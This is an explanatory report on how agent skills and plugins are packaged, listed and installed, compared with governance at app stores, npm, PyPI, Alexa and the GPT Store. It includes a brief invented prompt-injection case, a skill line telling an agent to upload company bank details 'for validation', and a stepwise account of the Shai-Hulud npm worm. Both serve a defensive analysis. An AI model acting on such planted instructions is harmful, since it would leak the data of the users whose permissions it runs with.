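# Marketplaces for AI agent skills and plugins: growth, duplication and governance

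## What an agent skill is and how a marketplace lists it

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an AI agent reads to do a particular task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. By then, more than 70 agent products supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

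People share skills through public marketplaces. One of these, skills.sh, reached a million listings in about seven months, according to Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement of the handover. Listings can outnumber distinct skills, though, because the same folder can appear in several marketplaces, or many times in one under different owners. The design of the format partly explains this duplication.

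### What a skill adds to an agent

A large language model produces text in response to text. An agent connects the model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. The model selects an action, receives the result and selects another action until the task is done.

Agents usually lack local knowledge. An agent may be able to review code in general but not have the checks that one team insists on, so the user has to explain them every time. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes two older remedies and their drawbacks. Putting every procedure into the prompt uses up space on every turn, and retraining the model takes so long that the procedures go out of date before it finishes. A skill is stored outside the model, and the agent loads it only when a task calls for it.

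Researchers use the word more loosely than the marketplaces do. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six senses of "skill", from stored program functions to sets of trained model weights. The marketplaces deal in one of the six, the folder built around a file called SKILL.md. Here is an invented example for an accounts department:

```markdown
---
name: invoice-check
description: Compares supplier invoices with purchase orders and lists
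  mismatches. Use when the user asks to check or verify an invoice.
---

# Invoice check

1. Run scripts/extract_lines.py on the invoice to get its line items.
2. Find the purchase order with the same number in the orders folder.
3. List every line where the quantity or the price differs.
4. If the invoice is in a foreign currency, read references/currency.md
   before comparing prices.

Never mark an invoice as approved. Leave that to the user.
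```

The part between the two rows of dashes is the front matter, a short header of labelled values. Everything below it is the body, which is written in ordinary language. The file is in a folder also called `invoice-check`, next to a `scripts` folder with the Python program and a `references` folder with the note on currencies.

The agent doesn't read all of this at once. Every compatible agent loads skills in three stages, according to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers:

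1. When a session starts, the agent's software scans the skill folders on the machine and shows the model the name and description of each skill. This costs 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. The user asks, say, for a check on a supplier's bill. The model finds a description that fits and opens the whole SKILL.md, which the author should have kept under 5,000 tokens.
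3. The agent opens other files only as the instructions point to them. In the example it runs the Python program straight away and may never read the note on currencies.

Twenty installed skills take up 1,000 to 2,000 tokens at the start of a session, whereas loading twenty full files of the recommended maximum length would take 100,000.

Most agents rely on the model to choose a skill in the second stage, without keyword matching. The description therefore has to make the case for using the skill as well as identify it. If five near-copies of one skill are installed, their descriptions are nearly identical and give the model little basis for choosing between them. If copies share a name, the one in the current project by convention overrides the one in the user's home folder. The guide advises developers to log a warning when this happens, since the user may not know that one skill has hidden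 another.

The third stage also has the side effect that code can run on a user's machine when neither the user nor the model has read it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that launched the format, uses a skill for PDF forms as its worked example. The skill includes a Python script that extracts the form fields. Claude can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context, which saves tokens and gives consistent results.

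### Required, optional and missing fields

Agent Skills' *Specification* is short. An author must supply two fields and may supply four more:

| Field | Status | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | Required | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, identical to the folder's name |
| `description` | Required | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | Optional | The name of a licence or of a licence file in the folder |
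| `compatibility` | Optional | Up to 500 characters on the product, software or network access that the skill needs |
| `metadata` | Optional | Any other labelled values |
| `allowed-tools` | Optional, experimental | Tools approved in advance for the skill |
| Version, dependencies, origin | No field | An author can improvise, for instance with a version number under `metadata` |

The last row matters most for what follows. An author can write `version: "1.0"` under `metadata`, as one example in the specification does, but this is a private convention, and no other program has to look for it or have a way to determine what to compare it with. An author can also mention dependencies in free text under `compatibility` or in the body, where a person may notice them but an installer probably won't detect them. The specification has no field for the origin of an adapted skill. The programmer Willison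 (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", with the `metadata` field as his example.

The developer guide recommends some leniency even about the required fields. An agent should warn about a name that breaks the rules but still load the skill, so that skills written for other products work. It should skip a skill only if the description is missing or a program can't parse the front matter.

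The SKILL.md format leaves the body of the file entirely to the author. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) sorted the sections of 238 SKILL.md files, one per repository, into 44 kinds of content under 13 broader headings. The files came from heavily starred repositories, so the results describe popular skills better than typical listings. Still, with that much variety, a program can't count on finding a given piece of information in the same place in every file.

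### Plugins and MCP servers

Anthropic's *Plugins overview* defines a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code as a directory of components that the agent installs and loads as one unit. These components can include skills, MCP servers, definitions of helper agents, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at fixed moments, such as after every edit.

An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call outside software. The accounts department's server might provide a tool that looks up a purchase order in the company's database. The invoice skill would explain when to look one up and what to do with the result. The server runs as long as its plugin is enabled, while the skill is only text until the model picks it.

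Plugins also include more metadata than standalone skills. A plugin usually has a manifest, a small file that gives its name and, optionally, a version number. It can declare other plugins it depends on, which Claude Code then installs too. If someone publishes a skill's folder separately from its plugin, the skill no longer comes with the manifest.

The meaning of "plugin" is not quite standard. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, uses the word for both packaged bundles and extensions written in code. The extensions must state which version of OpenClaw they were built for.

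### Registries, indexes, directories and repositories

"Marketplace" covers at least four arrangements, and they differ in who puts an entry there and who holds the files.

In a registry, authors publish skills directly; the clearest example is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload skills, and the registry stores the files and tracks version numbers, changelogs and downloads. Each release creates a version record that nobody can alter, as OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains, and the public page shows the owner, the attributed source and the security scan status.

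An index, such as SkillsMP, lists skills that its operator found elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. For example, SkillsMP lists a skill on how to publish skills with GitHub's command-line tool, and the listing's address points back to the repository where GitHub develops that tool. The author of a skill in an index may not have submitted it or even know it is listed.

A vendor chooses what to include in its curated directory. Claude Code adds one such directory, `claude-plugins-official`, the first time a user starts an interactive terminal session. Only repositories under Anthropic's GitHub account can use that name, which makes impersonation harder. Anthropic also runs a community marketplace for third-party plugins, which users have to add themselves. Entries there have passed automated validation and safety screening, and the catalogue pins each to one exact state of its source code.

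The fourth arrangement is a Git repository (a folder of files with a recorded history) that contains a catalogue file. Anthropic calls this a plugin marketplace and describes it as "a catalog, not a hosted store". The file, `marketplace.json`, must include a name, an owner and a list of plugins, each with a name and a source from which to fetch it. The source can be a folder in the same repository or another location, such as a zip file on a web server. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* mentions one early example, the engineer Seth Hobson's GitHub repository, which offers over 80 specialised helper agents through plugins. Anyone can set up such a marketplace in a few minutes. Anthropic's official directory is technically one too, and differs only in that Anthropic controls the entries.

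By the definitions above, skills.sh is an index with an installer attached, although Jones and many others call it a registry. The documentation of its installer, Vercel's *skills*, lists commands to add, find, update and remove skills but none to publish them; the files stay on GitHub or another host. According to the skills.sh *CLI Reference*, the site ranks skills by the install data that the installer sends back.

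The overlap inflates any count of skills. If an author keeps one skill in a public GitHub repository with a catalogue file, the repository is itself a plugin marketplace. SkillsMP may also pick up the skill, skills.sh may list it, and somebody may upload it to ClawHub. The same unmodified skill would then have four listings.

### What happens during an installation

The command `npx skills add vercel-labs/agent-skills --skill web-design-guidelines` fetches a single skill from a repository run by Vercel, the web-hosting company behind skills.sh. According to a quick-start guide on Mintlify, the installer identifies the source as a GitHub repository, downloads its files and looks for folders that contain a SKILL.md. It then checks which coding agents are on the machine and prompts the user to choose which skills to install and which agents to install them to.

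Then it writes the skill to disk. For Claude Code, it goes in `.claude/skills/` inside the current project, or in the same path under the user's home directory to make it available in every project. On a machine with several agents, the recommended method is to keep one local copy and give each agent a pointer to that copy, not to GitHub, though the user can choose separate copies. From the next session on, the agent finds the folder, reads the skill's name and description, and can use the skill.

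A skill folder normally contains no record of where it came from. Some installation commands don't create one. For example, the command in Open Skill Index's *Claude-skill-registry-data marketplace-structure*, a listing on a smaller index, clones a repository into a temporary folder and copies out the one skill. Other tools keep a record outside the skill folder. ClawHub's command-line program writes installed versions to a lockfile, a file that records exactly what an installation used. According to skills.sh's *npx-skills*, the skills.sh installer also has a lockfile, which contains the source, the path and a fingerprint of the contents. That is a user's description, but the installer's update command could hardly work without a similar record. Copying the skill folder into another repository leaves either lockfile behind.

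The main exception is `gh skill`, an installer that GitHub (2026) released in April 2026. It writes the repository, the version reference and a fingerprint into the front matter of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when it is copied. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, when the tool checks for updates and finds a skill from another installer, it has to prompt the user for the source repository.

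A skill on publishing listed on SkillsMP says that `gh skill publish --fix` removes the metadata added when a skill was installed. Someone who installs another person's skill, edits it and uses this option before republishing therefore removes the metadata linking it to the original. There may be a good reason to remove it, since old tracking data could direct the next user's update to the wrong repository. GitHub's `gh skill install` has an option to fetch the upstream source when it detects a republished skill, but presumably it can detect one only if the metadata is still there.

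Plugins are easier to keep up to date. Claude Code also runs them from local copies, but it records each plugin's name and marketplace, so it can find new versions. By default, it automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces but not from third-party ones.

### Why a text file can have real effects

A SKILL.md file has an effect only when an agent treats its text as instructions and acts on them with the user's permissions. If the user can delete a folder or read a file of passwords, the agent generally can too. Someone could add a line to the invoice skill telling the agent to upload the company's bank details "for validation", and the agent might do it even though the line contains no program code.

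At the launch in 2025, Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out, and advised users to read all the bundled files of any skill from a less trusted source. GitHub states that it does not verify the skills its tool installs. Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for the software company Red Hat, that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), with "no centralized vetting, no code signing, no runtime sandboxing". The claim about vetting is too broad, since plugins in Anthropic's community marketplace are screened, but it is roughly right for a catalogue in somebody's own repository.

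How much harm a bad instruction can do depends on the agent's settings, since many agents can ask before they act. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues propose that, ideally, a skill *s* should activate only if *T*ₛ ⊆ *T*ₚₑᵣₘᵢₜₜₑd, meaning that the current context permits every tool the skill declares. The closest field in the actual format is `allowed-tools`, which is optional, experimental and not supported equally by all agents. For most skills, then, a program would have no declaration to check. Badhe and colleagues also rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, while a conventional tool has a fixed description of its inputs that software can test in advance.

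Agents also load skills from the project they are working in, so a newly downloaded repository can introduce instructions that the user never installed. The developer guide suggests that agents load these skills only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

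## What app stores, package registries and earlier assistant stores had learned by 2025

Asking users whether they trust a project folder leaves the decision to people who may know nothing about the author of the skills in it. Operators of older software catalogues take on part of that decision. Apple and Google run app stores for phones, and programmers share code through npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. In any catalogue of this kind, someone has to do eight jobs:

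- identify publishers, so that somebody answers for each entry
- keep names unique, so that a request for `invoice-check` leads to one product
- record versions, so that users know what they have and can return to an earlier release
- mark entries that something else has replaced
- review entries before listing them
- remove bad entries afterwards
- warn people who have already installed a bad entry
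- hear appeals from publishers who think the operator got it wrong

Apple and Google do much of this work before they publish an app, while the code registries do most of it after publishing a package. Several of npm's rules stem from a single incident in 2016.

### How Apple and Google review apps

Apple reviews every new app and every update before customers can download it. In 2025 it reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. One app can be submitted several times, so the 23% isn't the share of apps that Apple rejected permanently. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after a rejection.

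Much of this is ordinary quality control. Apple recorded 1,354,418 rejections under "performance", the heading in its *App Review Guidelines* for apps that crash, contain placeholder text, hide features or have inaccurate descriptions. A reviewer can find many of those faults by running the app. A skill would be harder to test this way, because the effect of its instructions depends on the model and on the user's other tools.

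Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play and repeats checks after publication. Google says it blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. In 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 accounts, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google credits its identity checks and compulsory pre-review checks with keeping bad actors away. That may explain the drop, but the totals would also fall if Google caught a smaller share of bad apps, and nobody has counted the ones it missed. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) points out that some bad apps do get into Apple's App Store.

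### Copies, clutter and abandoned apps

Rule 4.1 of Apple's App Store Review Guidelines, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *November Update to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2025), forbids developers from making minor changes to another app's name or interface and passing the result off as their own. It also forbids using another developer's icon, brand or product name without approval.

Developers may not fill the store with variants of their own apps either. In April 2026 one developer posted a rejection notice on Apple's forum under the title *4.3a*. Apple had rejected the app because it shared "a similar binary [compiled program], metadata, and/or concept" with the developer's earlier submissions. Apple's stated reason was that repackaged apps clutter the store and make it difficult for users to discover new ones. Apple can therefore reject an app without establishing who copied whom.

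Apple's rule 4.3(b) covers app categories that are already full, such as flashlights and fortune telling. The old text barred new apps in them unless they offered something unique and of high quality. In June 2026 Apple extended the rule to apps already in the store. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple may now remove these apps if their developers don't update or improve them, or if they attract no customers.

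Apple removes few apps for copying. It took down 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud, 418 for spam and 279 as copycats. Apple probably stops most copies at review. Its 415,532 rejections under "design" include copycats, spam and apps that do too little, although Apple doesn't publish a separate figure for each. If review does stop most copies, a marketplace that lists first and cleans up later shouldn't expect to remove so few.

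The other large group of removals, 72,271 apps, came from a clean-up of outdated software. Under Apple's *App Store Improvements*, an app is at risk of removal if its developer hasn't updated it for three years and almost nobody has downloaded it in the past twelve months. The developer then has 90 days to submit an update. Apple extended this period from 30 days in April 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Gives Developers More Time to Update 'Outdated' Apps Before Removal* (2022). Apple immediately removes any app that crashes on launch. The download test protects old apps that people still want, but a finished game with a few loyal players can fail it even if nothing is wrong with the game.

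After such a removal, the developer keeps the app's name, and people who already have the app can keep using it. Fixes reach most phones automatically. In an average week of 2025, Apple counted 46.6 billion automatic app updates and 0.7 billion manual ones. Android's built-in scanner, Google Play Protect, also checks installed apps from any source and can warn the user, block an app or remove it. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

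### What developers object to

Developers complain that they can't predict the reviewers' decisions. Apple partly concedes this in its guidelines, where it borrows a judge's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", to describe content that goes too far. In *Unexpected 4.3 (Spam) rejection for an fully original application*, a thread on Apple's forum, the maker of a networking app protested that Apple had rejected a unique product as spam without giving a genuine reason, and asked for a manual review. Apple suggested booking an appointment with the review team. The thread has only the developer's account of the app, so it doesn't establish whether Apple was wrong, but it shows how little explanation a developer may get.

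Review also delays security fixes, because developers have to submit them like any other update. Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Apple also takes up to 30% of many digital sales, and one MacRumors reader objected to paying $100 a year for a developer account and still not being free to publish.

Apple says that review protects customers. It estimates that it prevented $2.23 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2025, but outsiders can't check that figure. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals that year and restored 423 apps, equivalent to 1.6% of the number of appeals. It says most of these removals concerned fraud or illegality. That would explain the low rate, but so would a reluctance by Apple to overturn its own decisions. Developers make little use of a separate EU complaints procedure. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*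 counts 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, with an average handling time of 3.96 days.

### Open publication on npm and PyPI

A package is reusable code that programmers install into their own software. Anyone with an account can publish one on npm or PyPI without waiting for a reviewer. The volume alone makes Apple's method impractical. GitHub, which owns npm, reports that people publish over 30,000 packages a day there. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, according to its annual review, PyPI (2025).

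The registries require exact records instead of reviewing packages. Each package has a name unique within the registry, and each release has a version number. On npm, nobody can alter a version after publication. npm's current policy also prevents anyone from reusing the version's number, even if the author withdraws it. Each package also declares its dependencies, the other packages it needs, and the installer fetches those and their dependencies in turn.

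Suppose a billing program depends on a package for reading dates, which depends on another for trimming text. The billing program's author may never have heard of the text package, but the lockfile records its exact version, so a colleague who installs the program next year can get the same code. A SKILL.md file, by contrast, doesn't have to include a version number or a list of dependencies.

### The left-pad removal

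Until March 2016, authors on npm could withdraw their packages at any time. The programmer Azer Koçulu had a package called `kik`, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. The two couldn't agree, so the company asked npm to decide. npm gave the company the name because it expected most people who typed `npm install kik` to be looking for the company's code. npm's policy was to keep the old versions available, so the transfer would not have broken anyone's software.

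Koçulu, however, withdrew `kik` and 272 other packages without warning. One of them was `left-pad`, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many of them indirectly. According to npm, hundreds of installations failed every minute from 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March.

Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a functionally identical `left-pad` within ten minutes, but he numbered it 1.0.0. Some chains of dependencies required exactly version 0.0.3. Such exact requirements normally keep software stable, but here they prevented installations from using the equivalent copy. Those installations kept failing until npm restored the original from a backup, two and a half hours after the trouble began.

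npm changed its rules within about a week. Authors could now withdraw a version themselves only within 24 hours of publishing it. After that, npm said, support staff would check whether the removal would break anyone else's installation. If an entire package was removed, npm would put a placeholder under its name so that an attacker couldn't claim the name.

Some users immediately published packages that depended on every other package in the registry, so that every package had a dependent. npm contacted their authors and removed these packages too, according to its *on dependency squatter packages* (2016). In January 2020 npm began letting authors withdraw older packages without asking support if no other package depended on them, they had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and they had a single owner (npm, 2020). Authors can now withdraw a new package within 72 hours of publishing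 it, but only if no other package depends on it.

### How a registry marks a package as replaced

If an author wants to retire a package that others still use, npm recommends deprecation. The package remains available, but anyone who installs it sees a warning from its author, which can recommend a replacement. A fully deprecated package also drops out of npm's search results, according to npm's *deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions*. Deprecation would suit a skill marketplace with many superseded variants, since existing users could keep what works while new users are directed to a replacement. But it relies on authors to write the warning, and those who have abandoned a skill may not bother.

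PyPI still lets authors delete their projects, and deletions have caused several notable disruptions, according to the Python Enhancement Proposals, which Python's developers use to propose and record changes. Instead of deleting a bad release, authors can "yank" it. Installers then skip that release unless the user asks for exactly that version, according to PyPI's *Yanking*.

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* defines four statuses for whole projects. An active project is open as usual. An archived project's owner expects no further updates, and the registry accepts none. A quarantined project is generally unsafe, so nobody can install it. A deprecated project is obsolete, and another may have superseded it.

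PyPI already showed some project statuses on its web pages, where programs couldn't easily read them. In August 2025 it began sending them to installers too (PyPI, 2025). It then supported every status except "deprecated", so installers could detect that a project had ended but not that another had replaced it. PyPI also warned in the announcement against judging a project by its recent activity or GitHub stars, because people can manipulate these signals and a finished project may need no changes.

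PyPI also treats names differently from both npm and Apple. It won't arbitrate between active projects or reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach. Under PyPI's *Name Retention*, a project counts as abandoned only if the owner hasn't responded to at least three attempts to contact them, has published nothing for twelve months and shows no activity on the project's home page. Even then, PyPI may transfer the name to someone else but won't remove a project for abandonment alone. Apple, by contrast, removes the old app and keeps its name for the developer. PyPI's rule preserves code that old software may still need, but it takes staff time to apply. In 2025 PyPI handled more than 500 requests about names and cleared a nine-month backlog.

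### Look-alike names and the worm of 2025

Requiring unique names doesn't prevent similar ones. In an attack called typosquatting, someone registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for a programmer to type it by accident. PyPI now flags likely cases automatically when someone creates a project. It also removes empty packages that only occupy a name.

The worm that hit npm in September 2025 needed no misspelling, because it took over the real packages. GitHub learned of it on 14 September. The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, spread roughly as follows, according to GitHub and to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency:

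1. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and published an infected version of a popular package.
2. When someone installed it, a script ran and searched the machine for passwords and access keys.
3. The malware sent these to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository.
4. If it had found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in as that developer and published infected versions of their packages, which began the cycle again.

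GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. CISA told organisations to search their lockfiles for affected packages, including indirect dependencies nested several levels down, and to pin dependencies to safe versions released before 16 September. Lockfiles let an organisation find out fairly quickly whether it had installed an infected package, whereas someone who had copied skill folders between repositories would have had no such record to search.

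By December, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) described a campaign in several waves. The security company ReversingLabs counted more than 1,000 infected packages across two of the waves, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). ReversingLabs also found that npm accounted for 90% of malicious open-source activity in 2025, while detections on PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its counts depend on what it looks for, but the size of the gap between npm and PyPI suggests that npm had the larger problem.

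### From stored tokens to verified publishing

The worm could spread by stealing long-lasting tokens, which work like passwords for programs, from developers' machines. Trusted publishing removes the need for these tokens. The package's author tells the registry once which repository and automated release process may publish it. At each release, that process proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires.

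PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, two months before the worm. npm had meant to let adoption grow at its own pace. After the attack, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* set out a stricter policy that would require authors to use one of three options: trusted publishing, a token that lasts at most seven days, or two-factor login from their own machine. Adoption takes time even at PyPI, where more than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishing and 17% of uploads carried an attestation, a signed statement that others can check.

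Trusted publishing shows where a release came from, but not whether the code is harmless. An attacker who controls the repository can publish through it just as the owner can. GitHub notes that it does give researchers a useful clue, because when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, someone may be releasing it with stolen credentials.

The registries therefore still have to look for malware. npm scans every package version and finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day. A person confirms each detection before npm acts, because at 30,000 packages a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

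A malicious release can reach many users within a few hours, so since July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. In June 2026 GitHub also announced that version 12 of the npm installer would no longer run packages' installation scripts by default. GitHub publishes known infected packages in its Advisory Database, and Dependabot can alert the owner of any project that already depends on one.

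### Alexa skills with the same spoken name

Amazon opened its voice assistant, Alexa, to outside developers in 2015 and called their apps "skills". These ran on servers the developers chose, so they were built very differently from today's skill folders, but the problem of selecting one was similar. A user said what they wanted, and from mid-2017 Alexa automatically enabled a matching skill.

The best evidence on the Alexa skill store comes from *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a 2021 security conference paper by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues. In January 2020 they collected 150,708 listings from the stores of seven countries. These listings covered 90,194 distinct skills, because developers often published the same skill in several countries.

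Amazon let different developers give their Alexa skills the same spoken name. In the US store, 9,948 of 58,725 skills (17%) shared a name with another skill. Someone who asked for "space facts" could have got any of 81 skills. Amazon didn't explain how Alexa chose, so Lentzsch and colleagues played the names of 232 pairs of skills to an Echo speaker and noted which skill started. In the 50 pairs whose skills had different numbers of ratings, the skill with more ratings had a clear advantage, with an odds ratio of 16 (1 would mean no difference).

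That doesn't prove that Alexa chose skills by their ratings, because its choices may have produced the ratings. A skill that starts automatically also appears in the user's companion app, where people can easily rate it. To test this, the researchers published two skills under one name. Alexa chose the newer one, which asked users for their country of residence. Twelve volunteers then rated the other skill, but Alexa didn't switch. The experiment was very small, with only two skills, but any marketplace that ranks entries by popularity could also be making the entries it ranks highly more popular.

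Amazon's review before listing had gaps as well. The researchers registered developer accounts as "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings" and published skills under those names, though Amazon stopped them from using "Philips". They also got a trip planner approved, then changed the code on their own server so that it asked users for their phone numbers. Amazon re-reviewed changes to a skill's settings and voice commands but not to the code behind it. An agent skill that fetches instructions from a web page would allow a similar change after approval.

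Despite these openings, Lentzsch and colleagues found no substantial abuse of look-alike names in practice. Some developers imitated their own skills so that Alexa would pick one of them more often. Much of the repetition came from templates. A local news company had 775 skills in the US store, each with a city in its name, and a German forecasting service had one for each of 406 cities. Apple's rule against repackaging one's own apps would probably have blocked both sets of skills.

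### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, in March 2023 and shut them down in April 2024. Between those dates it launched GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could make without programming, by writing instructions and uploading files.

When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, users had made more than three million GPTs, by OpenAI's count. That total includes GPTs that nobody ever listed, so it is a poor measure of the store's size, but it shows how quickly people produce such tools when each takes a few minutes to write. GPTs could share a title because OpenAI identified each one by a code in its web address.

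GPTs resemble agent skills more than Alexa's apps do, since GPTs and skills both consist largely of written instructions. But they differ in who controls the copies. When OpenAI ended plugins, they stopped working for everyone. The operator of a skill marketplace can delete a listing, but any copies of the skill folder that people have saved will keep working.

### How the stores compare

In the table, a dash marks a job on which Lentzsch and colleagues collected no evidence.

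| Job | App stores (Apple, Google) | Package registries (npm, PyPI) | Alexa skill store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify publishers | Registered developer accounts; Google also verifies identity | Accounts; trusted publishing ties a release to a repository | Accounts under company names, which Amazon checked unevenly |
| Keep names unique | Apple requires a unique name and reserves it after removal | One package per name, though look-alikes remain possible | Several skills could share one spoken name |
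| Record versions | Developers describe significant changes in each update | Numbered releases, which nobody can alter on npm; lockfiles | Developers could change server code without a new review |
| Mark what is replaced | Automatic updates overwrite old versions; Apple removes stale, little-used apps | npm authors can name a successor; PyPI marks archived projects and yanked releases | – |
| Review before listing | People and software check every app | No human review; PyPI flags look-alike names | Amazon tested each skill, partly by hand |
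| Remove after listing | Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025 | Staff remove malware; npm limits removal by authors | Amazon could cut a skill off centrally |
| Warn existing users | Google's Play Protect warns about or blocks harmful apps | Public advisories and Dependabot alerts; npm shows deprecation messages at installation | – |
| Hear appeals | Apple restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals in 2025 | npm support handles name disputes; a PyPI working group has the final say | – |

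## October 2025 to February 2026: from a file format to 40,000 listings

Agent skills began without a store. In September 2025 Claude became able to create spreadsheets, slides and PDFs by reading folders of instructions that Anthropic had written. In *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, Willison (2025) recalls that he analysed how the feature worked and described it less than a week before the company announced it. By 5 February 2026, skills.sh alone listed 40,285 skills.

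### The format spreads to rival agents

Anthropic opened plugins to all Claude Code users in October 2025, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches unified plugin support for Claude Code in public beta* (2025). It introduced plugin marketplaces at the same time. Skills followed on 16 October. Anthropic offered its own example skills through one of these marketplaces, according to its *Introducing Claude Skills*, but users could also install a skill by copying its folder manually.

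A skill could be used without Claude. On launch day, Willison pointed out that a user could tell OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, two rival coding agents, to read a SKILL.md file and do the task it described, even though neither agent had built-in support for skills. He predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of skills.

The programmer Numman Ali turned this trick into a product within ten days. On 26 October he released OpenSkills, a loader for other companies' agents. It writes a list of the installed skills into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read, and gives the agent a command for opening the one it needs. The first version made Anthropic's skills usable in Cursor, Windsurf and Aider. A second loader, Universal Skills, did the same job through an MCP server. Its instructions now begin with a note that most agents support skills themselves, so users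 may as well use the built-in support.

OpenAI was among the companies that added support for skills, at first without announcing it. Codex CLI had experimental support by the end of November. On 12 December, *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* (Willison, 2025) described a folder of skills inside ChatGPT with instructions for spreadsheets, text documents and PDFs.

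Anthropic published the specification as an open standard on 18 December. GitHub (2025) announced support in its Copilot agent the same day. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE (*Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard*, 2025) that he doubted the standard would catch on, because single vendors rarely set standards by themselves. Willison noted that by 20 December OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation and the Codex logo was on the standard's home page. Mueller's doubt was reasonable in general, but supporting this format took so little work that rivals had hardly any reason to hold out.

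Mahesh Murag, a product manager at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that people had by then created and shared "tens of thousands" of skills. He didn't explain how Anthropic had counted them. If he was roughly right, many skills existed before either of the two best-known marketplaces attracted much notice.

### skills.sh, ClawHub and OpenClaw

skills.sh grew out of one engineer's notes. Shu Ding, who works at Vercel, spent a weekend writing down what he knew about React, a popular tool for building websites. His colleague Andrew Qu repackaged the notes as a skill and found himself copying out nearly identical installation instructions for more than ten coding agents. So he wrote an installer that handled all of them, according to Vercel's *Skills Night*. Vercel then built the skills.sh ranking from its install data. The company's digest for 16 to 23 January, Vercel (2026), lists the installer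 and its "open agent skills ecosystem" among the week's highlights.

The other marketplace, ClawHub, was already running. OpenClaw's guide to it, *ClawdHub* (2026), dates from 6 January and describes a free public registry. The extra "d" came from Clawdbot, an earlier name of the agent OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger had started that agent in November 2025 as a weekend project to let people use WhatsApp and other chat apps to give orders to an assistant on their own computer.

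*Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project quickly became popular in late January after a post on the technology news site Hacker News drew attention to it. Steinberger changed the name twice, first because Anthropic's lawyers objected to "Clawd" and then because he didn't like the replacement. When he announced the final name, OpenClaw, the project had more than 100,000 stars (users' public bookmarks) on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in one week.

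Skills were central to OpenClaw's appeal. On 30 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw users were sharing thousands of skills on ClawHub. To join Moltbook, a social network for agents, a user only had to send their agent a link to a SKILL.md file with instructions for installing the skill and registering an account.

ClawHub was still small next to skills.sh. It held just over 3,000 skills on 2 February, according to Product Hunt's *OpenClaw Skills*, which describes a curated list drawn from ClawHub. The curators kept about 1,700. They excluded duplicates, spam and bulk-generated entries, but also skills related to cryptocurrency and those described in languages other than English, so the number they dropped isn't a count of duplicates.

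### From 2,179 listings to 40,285 in twenty days

The first large study of the growth was *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis* (2026), by Ling, Zhong and Huang of Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University. They collected every listing on skills.sh up to 5 February and recorded each skill's name, repository, number of installations and the date it first appeared on the site.

The site grew from 2,179 listings on 16 January to 40,285 twenty days later. It grew by an average of 15.7% a day, enough to double about every five days. The growth was very uneven. The site gained 8,857 listings on 25 January alone, 23% of all the additions in the period.

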